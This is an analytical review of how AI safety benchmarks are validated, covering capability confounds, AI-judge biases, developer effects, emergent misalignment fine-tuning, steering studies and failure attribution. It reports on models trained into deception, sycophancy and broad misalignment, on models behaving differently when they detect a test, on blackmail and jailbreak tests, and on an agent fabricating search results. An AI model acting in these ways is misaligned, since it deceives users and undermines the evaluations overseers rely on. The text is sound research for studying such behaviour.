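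The clearest evidence of a bad test is a high score achieved without the ability the test is meant to measure. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found this in the chat part of MSSBench, which tests whether models can judge if a request is safe given the situation in a photograph. For example, advice on photographing trains is harmless to someone above a rail yard but dangerous to someone on the track. Classifying a scene as unsafe whenever the photo's longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested. On a corrected set of photographs, this rule did no better than chance.

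The audit doesn't show that any model used image size. But a rule that uses only image size can score 82.3%, so a similar score from a model is poor evidence that it recognises danger. Treating safety as a many-sided concept doesn't explain why larger photographs would be more dangerous.

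## Ruling out capability, judges and shared training as causes of overlap

Scores on two harm categories can be correlated because something else affects both. More capable models might do better on each, a single impression might affect all of an AI judge's ratings, or developers might train their models against many harms at once. None of these would make the two categories a single construct, so researchers need to check for them before merging categories or claiming a general factor.

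### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out an early large-scale check for capability. They put models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks into one table and used the first principal component as a capability score. Then they calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results for 26 chat models:

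| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attack prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

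The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as well as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They warned that this allows "safetywashing", in which companies present capability gains as safety gains. The models date from the time of Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the figures are out of date, but the method still works.

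Capability alone would make ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate at about 0.66 (0.82 × 0.81), and TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test at about −0.54. A researcher who saw that negative correlation might conclude that truthfulness and resistance to flattery are opposed, even if both scores partly reflect honesty and the negative correlation came from capability. Adjusting for capability can therefore reveal a connection between two tests as well as remove one.

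How strongly a measure correlates with accuracy can depend more on the scoring rule than on the construct it is named for. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On the same test, one measure of calibration error, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at 0.201. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it is a poor way to compare models' calibration.

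### Holding capability constant

Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall capability score from the research group Epoch AI. Across the 19 models that had both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so the two share about 52% of their variance. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.88, so the shared variance could be anywhere from 16% to 78%.

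A partial correlation estimates what remains between two scores, A and B, after removing the part that a third variable, C, can predict:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) ÷ √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

Each r is the ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript. Take the correlation of 0.925 between deception and manipulation resistance. Petrova and Burden didn't publish either behaviour's correlation with capability, so this example borrows the general factor's 0.72 for both:

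(0.925 − 0.72 × 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72²) = 0.407 ÷ 0.482 = 0.84

Capability therefore explains little of this overlap. It could explain more of the overlap between ordinary pairs of behaviours, which correlate at 0.54 on average. If capability is related to each behaviour only through the general factor, a behaviour with a typical loading of 0.78 would correlate with capability at about 0.56. Controlling for capability would then lower the correlation for an average pair from 0.54 to about 0.33.

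The adjustment can remove too little of capability's effect if the capability index is imprecise. With a reliability of 0.8, each behaviour's correlation with true capability would be about 0.80 instead of 0.72, and the adjusted correlation of 0.84 would fall to about 0.79. The adjustment can also remove too much. Companies that can afford to train very capable models can afford more safety training, so the index may partly reflect a developer's resources. Recognising a manipulative request also takes some ability, so adjusting for capability would remove one of the reasons a model resists.

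Kearns uses a statistical model in which an AI model's size predicts its abilities, and its abilities predict its benchmark scores with some measurement error. On ability benchmarks, this removed the dominant factor that had looked like a proxy for size. The method would be worth trying on harm categories, although many developers don't publish the sizes of their models.

### Agent benchmarks after the adjustment

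Wang and colleagues designed their audit of agent benchmarks to address this problem. They measured capability by averaging models' standardised scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then adjusted each safety score for capability and compared it with three outcomes from other tests: succeeding at simulated customer service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks.

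| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Of the nine adjusted correlations, only the one between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance was statistically significant. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is evidence of convergent validity. Knowledge is unlikely to explain the correlation, since it barely correlated with jailbreak resistance. With only about twenty models, the other eight correlations don't establish that the constructs are separate.

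Capability's correlations changed with the choice of models. When Wang and colleagues added about twenty more models, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 to −0.16, and its correlation with jailbreak resistance went from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance. Still, researchers shouldn't use a capability correlation from one study to correct another study, except as an illustration.

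A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89 out of 1, and was among the weakest on GPQA. Its AgentHarm score doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts. MMLU and GPQA don't measure skill with tools, so adjusting for them may not remove this effect.

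R-Judge has a different problem. Its official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of records flagged as unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the score used. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records that a model clears, had a correlation of only 0.16.

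### Separating honesty from accuracy

Researchers can design a test that keeps capability out of the score instead of adjusting for it afterwards. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model what it considers true, then pressure it to say something else and check whether the two answers conflict. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of scenario, which include inventing statistics and continuing a draft that contains falsehoods. One of the six skips the opening question because the prompt supplies the facts.

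Suppose a museum opened in 1931. A model that has learned the wrong date and writes 1935 in a brochure is inaccurate but honest. Another model gives 1931 when asked neutrally but writes 1925 in the brochure because the client wants the museum to seem older. That model is dishonest, even though it is accurate when asked neutrally. A test that only counts false statements would score both brochures the same, and its scores would improve as models learned more dates.

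Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Most leading models also did well on existing truthfulness benchmarks, yet often lied under pressure. This is good evidence that accuracy and honesty are different constructs. But the method only works if the model answers the neutral question consistently, since a model that is guessing can contradict itself without lying.

The MASK result is hard to reconcile with Petrova and Burden's data, where deception has a loading of 0.955 on a factor that correlates 0.72 with capability. The two studies used different models and scenarios. Petrova and Burden also define good behaviour on deception as refusing to engage in deceptive practices, which may depend on refusal training as well as honesty. Running both tests on the same models would show which of these differences matters.

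### One impression, several ratings

Halo effects can create overlap even if capability contributes none. Suppose scores in two categories are unrelated across models, each with a variance of 1. A judge that favors some models' style then adds the same bonus to both of a model's scores, and this bonus has a variance of 0.25 across models. The categories will now correlate at 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. Adding more prompts won't remove this correlation, because the judge gives the bonus on every prompt.

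In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the size of the halo effect varied across the twelve AI judges. The average correlation left between an essay's trait ratings after adjusting for its quality ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When people and AI models rated the same essays on the same traits, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, although an initial comparison had suggested that the AI judges might be worse than trained people. Replacing an AI judge with a person therefore might not reduce halo.

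*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found far more overlap in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four AI judges compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most correlations between criteria were above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges can't tell the criteria apart. They may be right, but better chatbots probably give answers that are both more correct and more complete, so some of the overlap could be real.

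Their other finding is harder to explain away. A judge's ratings on the five criteria should largely determine its overall verdict, but they left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning turned off. A judge whose verdict has so little to do with its own ratings may not be using the criteria as instructed.

Petrova and Burden checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, against other models and against people. Judges from OpenAI and Google rescored about 450 transcripts, and the comparison showed no sign that Claude favoured Claude models. On 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's average scores. Neither check tests whether the judge's impression of a model makes that model's scores on different behaviours rise or fall together. When people and the judge marked which problematic behaviours had occurred,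 their agreement was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. They often agreed that a response was bad but not on what was wrong with it, which is a serious weakness if the score is supposed to identify a category.

### Eight evaluators, the same responses

Judges can also make categories look more separate than they are. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight harmfulness evaluators to 1,040 responses from two Llama models under the same attack. The evaluators included a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four GPT-4o judge prompts. One researcher also labelled every response by hand. The measured success rate of the attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was weaker:

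| Evaluator | Attack success on Llama 2 | Attack success on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The errors were concentrated in particular harm categories. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those concerned misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category, and misinformation accounted for 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed across both models. It also flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that humans had labeled safe. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

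A benchmark that relied on OpenAI Moderation would therefore tend to give models good misinformation scores whatever they wrote. A model's weapons score would partly depend on whether it mentions the bomb when it refuses. The two categories might look distinct in a factor analysis even if models handled both kinds of request the same way.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, so the disagreements affected a small share of them. Only 48 attacks were successful according to the human labels, and another annotator might have labelled some of them differently. The gap between the two models was statistically significant for OpenAI Moderation but not for the HarmBench classifier after correction for multiple tests. Even so, a category score often depends on such a small number of failures.

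A judge that is equally harsh to every model does not affect a correlation, because correlations ignore averages. This matters because harshness is easy to change by accident. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested AI judges that marked answers as correct or incorrect. It found that more detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and that switching judge models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

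A judge that changes partway through a study can make unrelated harm categories correlate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one version update lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000. If an update lowers every category score by one standard deviation for half of the AI models, two unrelated categories will correlate at about 0.2. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the judge's version fixed or by rescoring the earlier responses after an update.

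### Keeping a judge's ratings apart

The simplest way to keep one judge's biases from affecting both scores is to use a different judge for each category. Having two judges score both categories is more informative, and it applies the multitrait-multimethod matrix to judges instead of formats. If deception and manipulation correlate at 0.80 when the same judge scores both, but at 0.65 when a different judge scores each, about 0.15 of the correlation comes from sharing a judge.

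Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on their strongest result because OpenAI models judged both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. Replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered the adjusted correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67, so a shared judge doesn't explain most of it.

However, judges from different companies aren't fully independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language model judges with two specialised classifiers on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. Among the errors each classifier made most confidently, the language models repeated 96.0% for one classifier and 86.5% for the other. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half. A correlation between scores from different judges may therefore still include some shared bias.

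Another remedy is to ask about one criterion per call, so that the judge never sees its other ratings. The grading software *Autorubric* (2026) does this to stop judges from mixing up criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, separate calls cut the typical halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges tested this way improved. But when Feuer and colleagues scored criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably while the ranking of the models did not. Separate calls seem to reduce the spillover between ratings of a single response, but they may do much less about a judge's preference for certain models, which can affect every call.

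They also can't help if the judge ignores the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations but not changing the responses. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, a judge like this could give nearly the same score for "deception" and "toxicity" because it was reading the same response.

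The most direct test is to vary one construct in a response and see which scores change. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a customer, "Your policy doesn't cover floods, you idiot."

| Edit | Toxicity score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "you idiot" | Should improve | Should stay the same |
| Change "doesn't cover" to "covers" | Should stay the same | Should get worse |
| Change "doesn't" to "does not" | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

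If deleting an insult from a response also improves its deception score, the judge is creating overlap between the two categories. A judge whose insult and deception scores stay the same after every edit is consistent, but it can't be used to measure either harm.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used edits of this kind to test seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't matter, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that only made it more confident. These figures may not carry over to harm categories, but they are a good reason not to accept consistency as proof that a judge works.

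### Developers who train against everything at once

Shared training is the hardest of the three explanations to rule out. In this invented example, examples about hate speech improve only the hate score, and examples about privacy improve only the privacy score:

| Developer | Hate examples | Privacy examples | Hate score | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 50 |
| L | 10,000 | 10,000 | 75 | 65 |
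| M | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90 | 80 |

The scores correlate at exactly 1, although the two kinds of training are unrelated. This happens because the developers do different amounts of safety training and each splits it evenly between hate and privacy. If a fourth developer used 100,000 hate examples and 1,000 privacy examples, its model would score 90 on hate and 50 on privacy. Someone relying on the correlation would predict a privacy score of 80.

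Petrova and Burden's results are consistent with this explanation. Their published scores imply that developer identity accounts for about 85% of the variation in overall alignment between the 24 models. Assigning the models to nine developers at random would account for about 35% on average. The general factor could therefore largely reflect differences between companies. Those differences include size, data and writing style as well as safety training, so the 85% doesn't estimate the effect of safety training alone.

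Wang and colleagues found that models' ranks still differed by developer after adjusting for the models' knowledge. The effect of developer was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, on a scale where 1 would mean that the developer explained all the remaining variation in ranks. Some developers had only three or four models in this comparison, so the estimates are rough.

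Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could have produced their factor. They also suggest that, if the behaviours do cohere, training on one might transfer to others and developers might not need to address each separately. Correlations between finished models can't support that advice, because developers K, L and M would get the same perfect correlation with no transfer at all. A developer who stopped privacy training because of that correlation would release a worse model.

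Testing models that haven't had safety training is a partial check on whether that training causes overlap. Ren, Basart and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. Resistance to sycophancy correlated with capability at −0.66 in these models, almost the same as in the chat models, so safety training at the chatbot stage can't have caused the correlation in the base models. A similar comparison for pairs of harm categories would be useful, although base models often don't answer prompts in the way a chatbot benchmark requires.

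Researchers can also subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and correlate what is left. If hate and privacy scores still rise and fall together among one company's models, differences between companies don't fully explain the correlation. This method needs many models per developer, and three of the nine developers in Petrova and Burden's study have only one. It also can't distinguish a shared mechanism from a company improving its hate and privacy training together with every release. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the training for one behaviour and keep the training for the other the same.

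## Changing one behaviour to see whether another changes

To find out whether two behaviours share a mechanism inside one model, researchers change one, leave everything else alone as far as possible, and check whether the other changes too. They usually change the first behaviour by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) or by steering (adding numbers to the model's activations, its internal signals, while it runs).

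### One-way and two-way dissociations

One intervention might make a model exploit people more but not lie more, while another makes it lie to people more but not exploit them more. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. For example, some stroke patients understand speech but struggle to produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. If both abilities depended entirely on a single mechanism, damage to it couldn't produce both kinds of patient.

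When researchers find only half of the pattern, one behaviour may simply be harder to move. Imagine that a single disposition, *t*, controls exploitation and lying through σ, the S-shaped function from item response theory:

P(exploits) = σ(*t*)

P(lies) = σ(*t* − 5)

Raising *t* from −2 to 0 increases exploitation from 12% to 50%, but lying only from 0.1% to 0.7%. A researcher testing 100 prompts could easily miss the change in lying and wrongly infer that the two behaviours have separate mechanisms. But raising lying to 12% would require a *t* of 3, which would put exploitation at 95%. An intervention that raised lying to 12% without changing exploitation would therefore rule out this single disposition as the explanation for both.

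A null result means little if the test of the other behaviour can't detect a change. When both behaviours change, the intervention may have affected two separate mechanisms, or made the model worse at answering anything. Good experiments therefore include a control model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, and a separate test of the model's general ability.

### Emergent misalignment

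In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, or arguing for wiping out humanity. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to unrelated behaviour "emergent misalignment".

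The effect is real but less general than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill before their alignment measurably worsened. So insecure coding can rise without broad misalignment, but this doesn't show the reverse, and misalignment may take more training to appear.

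The newest replication, from November 2026, measures which behaviours change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect legal, financial and career advice. They tested eight behaviours with 3,202 prompts, leaving out prompts on the subject of a model's own training data. Their measure is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that training used up:

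shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.233, compared with −0.023 for control models trained on harmless answers, mostly to the same prompts. The spread was therefore caused by the content of the bad answers rather than by fine-tuning itself. After training on insecure code, these models gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but discrimination still shifted by 0.18.

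The eight behaviours also tended to move together. Domingues and colleagues calculated an effective number of dimensions from the eigenvalues of the shifts:

effective dimensions = (sum of eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of squared eigenvalues)

This would be 8 if the behaviours shifted independently and 1 if their shifts were perfectly correlated. It was 1.63, and one component explained 77.5% of the variance.

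Much of that could arise because the training changed some models more than others. The researchers first removed differences between datasets, but not differences between models. The average shift was 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left part of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged. A model that barely responds to training will score near zero on all eight behaviours, and a responsive one will score high on all eight, even if the training alters eight separate mechanisms. The comparison with the control models is better evidence that narrow training changes other behaviours.

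Deception was the main exception to the common pattern. In Gemma 4 31B it shifted by 0.425, while no other behaviour shifted by more than 0.066. The formula exaggerates this contrast because the model already gave deceptive answers 70% of the time. The raw increase was 12 percentage points, compared with at most 7 for any other behaviour. Unreliable scoring may also make deception look more separate than it is. The AI judges agreed least with human labels on deception and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the two behaviours least correlated with the overall shift.

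Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for response length, most of the apparently rapid recovery after retraining disappeared.

Retraining can also change two highly correlated measures by different amounts. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on 800 wrong trivia answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the models' worst responses reached 0.71, and their stated preference for harmful options in hypothetical scenarios reached 0.92. After retraining on the correct answers, the stated preference fell to 0.09, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.90 across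 15 models, but using stated preference alone to assess the retrained models would have missed most of the remaining harm.

Some evidence points to shared mechanisms inside the models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and found that some of the same attention heads (components that pass information between words) were involved in their misbehaviour. At three of these locations, one model's activations could partly substitute for another's. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning changed activations in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. One explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours, is that narrow training strengthens a bad persona the model could already represent, though researchers still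 dispute this.

### Thirty-six questionnaire items

Psychologists call three antisocial traits the "Dark Triad": Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on one of these traits would also strengthen the others. They fine-tuned seven models on personality questionnaire items, each paired with the answer that scores highest on the trait. The Machiavellian dataset had only 36 items. They then tested the models with a different questionnaire, moral dilemmas, and a game in which a player can lie to a partner for a larger payoff.

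| Measure | Before training | After Machiavellian training | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3 |
| Psychopathy, 1 to 5 | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3 |
| Endorses harm that no moral theory would justify | 22.3% | 54.0% | 50% |
| Endorses harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 50% |
| Selfish lies in three rounds | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.5 |

Training models on Machiavellianism raised their psychopathy scores more than their Machiavellianism scores. Models trained on narcissism or psychopathy ended up scoring highest on Machiavellianism. The three traits are hard to change separately, at least as measured by questionnaires.

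The rise in lying is less convincing. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning left the models worse at following instructions, and the Machiavellian models told 1.43 lies in three rounds, close to the 1.5 expected from a model answering at random. Endorsement of unjustified harm also moved to about 50%, the level random answering would produce. Random answering can't explain the increased endorsement of harm for a greater good, which moved away from 50%, or the questionnaire scores. But the study doesn't establish that training on Machiavellian attitudes made the models deceptive.

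### Exploitation without deception

The main evidence for separate mechanisms is *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, May 2026), a steering study of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Berg and Lulla used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. They compared the model's answers in a manipulative persona and in a kind one, and picked three features that differed sharply between the two. These were labelled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. They then amplified all three features and tested the model five times.

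Across 12 everyday scenarios, the model's average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale of antisocial choices. Scores rose from 2 to 4 for reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage and for taking credit for a team's work. Scores stayed at 1 in two deception scenarios, one about letting a colleague take the blame and the other about hiding a defect in a car. Choices in a lying game didn't change either. Berg and Lulla report an effect of 10.6 standard deviations on the 12 scenarios, but that figure is so large mainly because repeated runs of one model are nearly identical.

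The lying game probably couldn't have detected a change. Its results stayed the same when the researchers told the model to be deeply Machiavellian, although that instruction raised the model's average on the scenarios to 4.83. The model also sent the same message when they swapped the payoffs of the two options. The two deception scenarios are better evidence, because steering didn't change their scores but the Machiavellian instruction did. It must have raised both from 1 to at least 3, since an average of 4.83 over 12 items is only two points short of the maximum total.

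The conclusion also depends on what counts as deception. Berg and Lulla class letting a useful misunderstanding continue as exploitation, and steering raised it from 2.0 to 3.6. Steering also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both are arguably deceptive under Shi and colleagues' definition, which includes sustaining a false belief. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that steering increased some kinds of exploitation and concealment but did not change two other kinds of dishonesty.

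This result and the Gemma 4 31B result, in which deception rose and little else did, do not establish a double dissociation. They come from different models, interventions and tests, and each could arise because one set of prompts was more sensitive than the other.

### Training for sycophancy

Two studies from 2026 trained models to be sycophantic and found different effects on other behaviours. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (June 2026), Baek, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS and Qwen models on examples of agreeing with users. Measures of harmful compliance, untruthfulness, lying and general misalignment rose by less than five percentage points. But evaluation awareness, or how well a model detects a test, increased, and the increase was statistically significant in three of four models. The researchers measured it by whether the model coded differently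 when the text around a request read like an AI researcher's writing.

In contrast to this apparent one-way dissociation, Domingues and colleagues found that training models on sycophancy changed other behaviours nearly as much as sycophancy itself. The models shifted by an average of 0.33 across deception, dangerous content, hostility to humans, abuse and discrimination, and by about 0.38 on the 71 sycophancy questions whose subjects were absent from the training data.

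Differences in the training data or in the models might explain the disagreement. Agreeing with somebody's mistake about science requires saying something false, but agreeing with their political opinion doesn't. About a quarter of the examples that Domingues and colleagues used concern science. Training the same models on both datasets would help separate these explanations.

Sycophancy may not be a single behaviour either. In the November study, training that neither targeted sycophancy nor covered politics still made models agree with users' political views more often, with an average shift of 0.25. The same training barely changed how often models gave up an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", with an average shift of 0.005.

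### Directions for traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Researchers compute it by averaging the activations on prompts that bring out the trait and subtracting the average on prompts that bring out its opposite. The cosine similarity of two persona vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

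Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a sycophancy direction with directions for six personality traits in small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion and had little or no relation to those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also resembled the direction for honesty and humility, which is odd because flattery is associated with low scores on that trait. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty explains this, but the directions might partly reflect a polite writing style. The results are preliminary, and they can't show whether sycophancy and deception share a mechanism because none of the six traits is a harm category.

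A feature's label can also be misleading. Berg and Lulla tried a second set of features, whose labels mentioned narcissism, Machiavellian concepts and threats. Amplifying these features made the model describe itself as more antisocial but didn't change its choices in the scenarios.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Researchers have studied refusal more directly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusing hate speech, declining tasks beyond the model's abilities, and not answering questions that are too vague. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it was close to 0 for several pairs. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

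Strengthening any of these directions still had much the same effect. The models refused more of the requests they should refuse, and also more harmless ones, until both rates were close to 100%. The main difference was in how they refused, with some responses citing a policy and others asking for missing information. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations into features, they found a core set of features that many kinds of refusal shared, plus others specific to particular kinds.

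The choice of harmless prompts may account for part of the similarity. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, so all ten point away from ordinary requests. Any two of these ten would have a similarity of 0.5 even if the average activations for the ten kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts all differed from one another in unrelated ways and by equal amounts. Matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject would reduce this problem.

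In September 2026, Park, Jeong and colleagues did this for 11 harm categories and three models (*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*). In one pair of prompts, the first asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the second asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. The researchers calculated a harm direction for each category and a general one for all categories together, then removed the general part from each category's direction. For example, if the general direction were (1, 0) and the hate direction (3, 4), removing the general part would leave (0, 4).

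Some of these remainders still carried information about harm. When the researchers added them to the activations for a harmless request, the models more often judged that the request could cause harm. Hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models, while several categories had almost none. The order of the categories by effect size was very similar across models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. The correlations for refusals were lower, from 0.59 to 0.80.

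Harmful judgements and refusals also responded differently to the same signals. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the hate signal raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals only 1.0% of the time. The illegal-activity signal raised harmful judgements by just 5.1 points but produced refusals 7.1% of the time. A single disposition that increased both responses couldn't produce this pattern, so it is the closest any of these studies comes to a double dissociation. However, the difference in refusals is only about six prompts, and the result distinguishes judgement from refusal, not hate from illegal activity.

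### Separate signals, one decision

Park and colleagues also found that separate categories can become connected as a language model processes text in successive layers. When they added a category's remainder at one layer, activations at later layers usually moved toward the general harm direction, and moved further than they did after random additions. Signals that are at right angles in earlier layers can therefore contribute to the same general signal later.

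Suppose a simplified chatbot has one signal for hate and another for weapons, and refuses whenever their sum reaches 5. A hateful request produces a hate signal of 3, and a request about weapons produces a weapons signal of 4, so the chatbot answers both. Training it to recognise hate better might raise the hate signal to 6, so it would refuse the hateful request but still answer the one about weapons. Lowering the threshold to 3 instead would make it refuse both, along with any harmless request whose signals add up to 3 or more.

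This chatbot represents the harm categories separately but applies a shared threshold when deciding whether to refuse. An experiment that changes how it recognises hate will therefore find a dissociation, while one that changes the threshold won't. This distinction also affects whether safety training in one category carries over to another. It may also explain why Joad and colleagues found 11 distinct directions with nearly the same effect on how often models refuse. Each direction could push the model toward the same threshold in a different way.

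## Deciding which category a failure belongs to

A chatbot that answers a hateful request may have failed to recognise the hate, or its threshold for refusing may be too high. The response looks the same either way, but the fixes differ. Failure attribution means deciding which construct or cause explains an observed failure. It includes both labelling a single incident and explaining why a model scores badly across a whole category, which are easy to confuse. Investigators usually have a transcript of an incident, which they can read, edit and rerun. A category score is an average, so explaining it is a statistical problem, and overlap between categories makes it much harder.

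### One hundred failures, two leading causes

Suppose an AI agent fails 100 tasks, and its developer sorts the failures with four labels.

| What happened | Failures | Labels that apply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped a required search | 30 | Goal deviation, instruction non-compliance |
| It skipped the search and invented the result | 10 | Goal deviation, instruction non-compliance, fabrication |
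| It searched but invented part of the result | 25 | Fabrication |
| A tool crashed | 35 | Tool error |

Annotators who must choose one label per failure might split the 40 skipped searches evenly between goal deviation and instruction non-compliance, but the counts change if they can choose every label that applies.

| Label | One label per failure | Every label that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal deviation | 20 | 40 |
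| Instruction non-compliance | 20 | 40 |
| Fabrication | 25 | 35 |
| Tool error | 35 | 35 |

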